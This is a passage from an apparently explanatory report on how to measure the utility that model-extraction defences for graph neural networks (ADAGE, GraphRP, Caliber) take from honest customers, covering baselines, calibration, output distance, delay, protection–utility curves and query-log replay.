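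| Target design | Undefended, whole test graph | Undefended, same community | Community with ADAGE | Unmatched loss | Matched loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 90.04 | 89.92 | 88.69 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| GIN | 88.30 | 87.32 | 84.24 | 4.06 | 3.08 |
| GraphSAGE | 90.75 | 90.15 | 89.74 | 1.01 | 0.41 |
| Graph Transformer | 96.72 | 96.23 | 94.42 | 2.30 | 1.81 |

The matched losses are smaller for all four designs, because this community was slightly harder than the graph as a whole. ADAGE therefore did less harm here than the main results suggest. (Xu and colleagues describe the comparison with fixed noise as a test of embeddings, but its figures for ADAGE are identical to those in their test of probabilities, so it probably used probabilities.)

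A baseline measured on different nodes can also hide a loss of utility. On Amazon, a GAT model that returned defended embeddings scored 92.58% on one community, 1.2 points above the undefended model's score on the whole test graph. Noise is unlikely to have improved the answers, and the community was probably easier than average. Without the undefended model's score on that community, there is no way to tell how much utility ADAGE took away.

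Jami, Altstidl and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Nodes Are Created Equal*, show that measured accuracy can depend on which nodes are tested. They kept a model's design fixed and drew many random test sets from the same graph. Accuracy varied with the average share of a test node's neighbours that were similar to it, which explained between 2% and 29% of the variation, depending on the graph and the design. They recommend giving every test set a similar mix of nodes. A researcher comparing advertisers with fraud teams can't do this because the two groups query different nodes, but can still use a separate undefended baseline for each group.

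Matching doesn't remove the variation between training runs. The GIN's defended accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.19 points over only five runs, so its true loss could plausibly be from under one point to almost six. GraphSAGE's measured loss was 0.41 points, but its true loss could be zero.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. About 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Banks rely on calibration when they multiply the probability of fraud by the amount at stake.

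The usual measure is expected calibration error. The tester sorts answers into bins by score and calculates:

ECE = sum over all bins of [ share of answers in the bin × |accuracy − average score| ]

Suppose 60 answers have an average score of 0.9 and 85% of them are right, while another 40 have an average score of 0.6 and 70% of them are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

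Like average accuracy, average calibration error can hide poor results for some groups of nodes. In *Enhance GNNs with Reliable Confidence Estimation via Adversarial Calibration Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a standard correction to the scores of a GCN. Calibration error fell overall on both PubMed and Cora, but it rose for one class in Cora and for the best-connected quarter of nodes in PubMed, where the correction made an overconfident model more overconfident. They note that in finance, accounts with many transactions are often the high-risk ones. They also measured calibration inside the largest community that the Louvain method found, and an owner could do the same for each community in ADAGE.

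The main results for ADAGE and GraphRP do not include calibration, but a simple example shows how swapping labels would affect it. Suppose a fraud model scores 100 accounts at 0.95 and 10,000 accounts at 0.05, and both scores are well calibrated. A defence then swaps 10% of the labels along with their scores. This leaves 1,090 accounts with a score of 0.95, of which only about 136 (12%) are fraudulent. A bank that trusted the scores would overestimate its expected losses on these accounts nearly eightfold. The overall calibration error would be only 0.09, because most of the 10,100 scores are unchanged. A fraud service should therefore measure calibration separately for the accounts it flags.

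### Output distance, delay and change over time

A defence can change a model's output probabilities without lowering its accuracy, as long as the top label stays right. The distance between the clean and defended outputs measures this change. Wen and colleagues use the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. If a defence changes (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2.

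On ENZYMES, a protein dataset, the target's accuracy was 64.67% with either GraphRP or gradient redirection, but the distance was 0.057 for GraphRP and 1.0 for gradient redirection. A customer who uses only labels would find the two defences equally good, but an advertiser who ranks by score would probably prefer GraphRP. The Caliber paper makes a similar point about noise, which customers who use full scores notice at much milder settings than customers who read only the top label.

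Distance alone does not measure harm. A change from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.8, 0.2) has the same distance as one from (0.55, 0.45) to (0.45, 0.55), but only the second changes the label. Counting changed labels is also useful because new errors and corrections can offset each other in the accuracy figure. If a defence makes 50 of 1,000 answers wrong and corrects 20 others, accuracy falls by three points, although 70 customers' answers have changed.

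Delay matters most to a bank that has to approve a payment while the buyer waits. ADAGE and GraphRP both add only a few percent to the average running time, but the bank also needs to know how long the slowest answers take. GraphRP's delay could depend on the size of the submitted graph, because calculating all the eigenvalues exactly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of nodes. Wen and colleagues avoid most of this work by computing only a few eigenvalues with a faster method.

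The extra computing work that Xu and colleagues suggest for customers with broad queries would only delay their answers. A test that measured only accuracy would show no loss of utility, even if each answer took a minute.

The owner should also record losses month by month, because harm that builds up can go unnoticed in a short trial. The bank in the earlier example reaches one new community a week under ADAGE. Its average probability of a swap is about 0.7% over the first six months but about 12% over 90 weeks.

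### The curve of protection against loss

Most defences have a setting that makes them stronger or weaker. To measure how much utility a defence takes away, a researcher can run it at many settings and plot the accuracy of the best copy against the utility that honest customers lose. If the defence is good, the curve drops steeply, because copies become much less accurate before customers lose much.

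Ranking two defences usually requires more than one point on each defence's curve. Suppose defence A reduces utility for customers by one point and leaves copies with 70% accuracy, while defence B reduces it by four points and leaves copies with 50%. Strengthening A until its copies also fell to 50% might bring the loss to two points or to 20, and the owner would need the rest of A's curve to find out which. The curves may also cross, so that A is better for mild protection and B for strong protection.

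Two points are comparable when they match on one of the measures. On ENZYMES, GraphRP and gradient redirection both cost the target 1.62 points of accuracy, but GraphSAGE copies reached 36.4% under GraphRP and 52.0% under gradient redirection. GraphRP was clearly better at that level of loss, at least for customers who need only labels. The comparison with fixed noise on ACM allows a similar check for ADAGE. These are the results for a GAT model:

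| Defence | Honest task's loss (points) | Accuracy of the copy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88.53 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 0.05 | 0.85 | 87.45 |
| Fixed noise, σ = 5 | 52.91 | 36.28 |
| ADAGE | 1.23 | 36.90 |

Weak noise reduced utility slightly less than ADAGE did but gave almost no protection. At nearly equal protection, ADAGE reduced utility by 1.23 points and fixed noise by 52.91. This is strong evidence in ADAGE's favour for a customer who stays in one community. A national retailer would have a different curve, because its activity spans many communities and would trigger the distortion, so each type of customer needs a separate curve. Copies that score 36% are close to guessing, and an owner who could tolerate copies that score 60% might choose a milder setting.

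Caliber tests three settings for one defence. The table gives the accuracy of an image model and a copy of it in percent, and losses in percentage points.

| Share of accuracy kept | Target | Copy | Target's loss | Copy's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 64.0 | 59.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 60.7 | 57.8 | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 85% | 54.3 | 54.2 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| 75% | 47.2 | 49.3 | 16.8 | 10.4 |

The service lost more accuracy than the copy at every setting, and at the strongest setting the copy was more accurate than the service. Caliber is meant only for accounts that a detector has already flagged, so most honest customers should lose nothing. If the detector wrongly flagged 22% of honest customers, the rate calculated for ATOM on Cora, their average loss at the strongest setting would be 0.22 × 16.8 ≈ 3.7 points with equal weights, but each flagged customer would lose about 16.8 points.

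The curve also depends on the attack, and a weak attack makes a defence look better than it is. At the 75% setting, a thief who sent each query 16 times and averaged the answers raised a copy's accuracy from 50.0% to 60.4%, close to what a copy reaches with no defence.

Zhao and colleagues' benchmark includes what they call a protection–utility plot, but its axes are the defended model's accuracy loss and F1 score. Both measure utility, so the plot can't show how much protection a defence provides in return for the utility it takes away. It also leaves out runs that lost more than 25 points, which would matter to the worst-served customers.

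### Replaying customers' queries

A better test would replay the queries of real customers, or realistic imitations of them, through each defence. It would need at least three kinds of customer: advertisers looking for similar users, investigators following linked accounts, and banks that score every payment. The test could work like this:

1. Send each customer's queries to the undefended model in their original order, and calculate the measure that customer needs.
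2. Choose a level of protection, such as no copy above 70% accuracy.
3. Adjust each defence until it reaches that level against the strongest known attacks, including ones that use few queries, repeat queries or divide them among several accounts. A defence that can't reach the level at any setting fails.
4. Replay the same queries through each adjusted defence, several times if its distortions are random.
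5. Report the weighted loss, the worst-served customer's loss, calibration, output distance and delay for each kind of customer and each month.

The order of the queries matters because ADAGE's distortion depends on what a customer has asked before. Replaying the log would also remove one obstacle to comparing ADAGE with GraphRP directly, since the log can include the customer identities that ADAGE needs and GraphRP can ignore them. Someone would still have to adapt GraphRP to predictions about single nodes, or ADAGE to predictions about whole graphs.

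A fixed log can't show how customers react to wrong answers. An investigator who is wrongly told that an account is legitimate may never look up the other members of its fraud ring, but the logged queries would continue as if the answer had been right. For fraud detection, the test should also include a simulated investigator who uses each defended answer to choose the next account to look up.

Researchers can build part of this test from public data. They could use the Elliptic Bitcoin dataset to imitate a bank, by sending every transaction in sequence, or an investigator, by starting from a known illicit transaction and following its links. For advertising, they could pick a seed list from a co-purchase graph and search for similar products.

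However, these graphs contain no record of who would query which node, in what order, or how they would use the answer. Researchers who invent a seed list must decide how widely it spreads across communities, which is the main point in dispute. Zhao and colleagues likewise take their queries from nodes set aside in public graphs, not from customers. The number of frauds also limits how precisely recall can be measured. If a log contains 100 frauds and the model catches 80, the measured recall is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way.

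Companies that sell access to GNNs are better placed to measure this loss, since they may already have the query logs. A company could keep returning accurate answers while privately recording what each defence would have returned, so customers would lose nothing during the test. It could publish the losses for each type of customer without releasing the queries. It would first have to exclude accounts that appear to be copying the model, because otherwise the harm a defence does to them would count as harm to honest customers.
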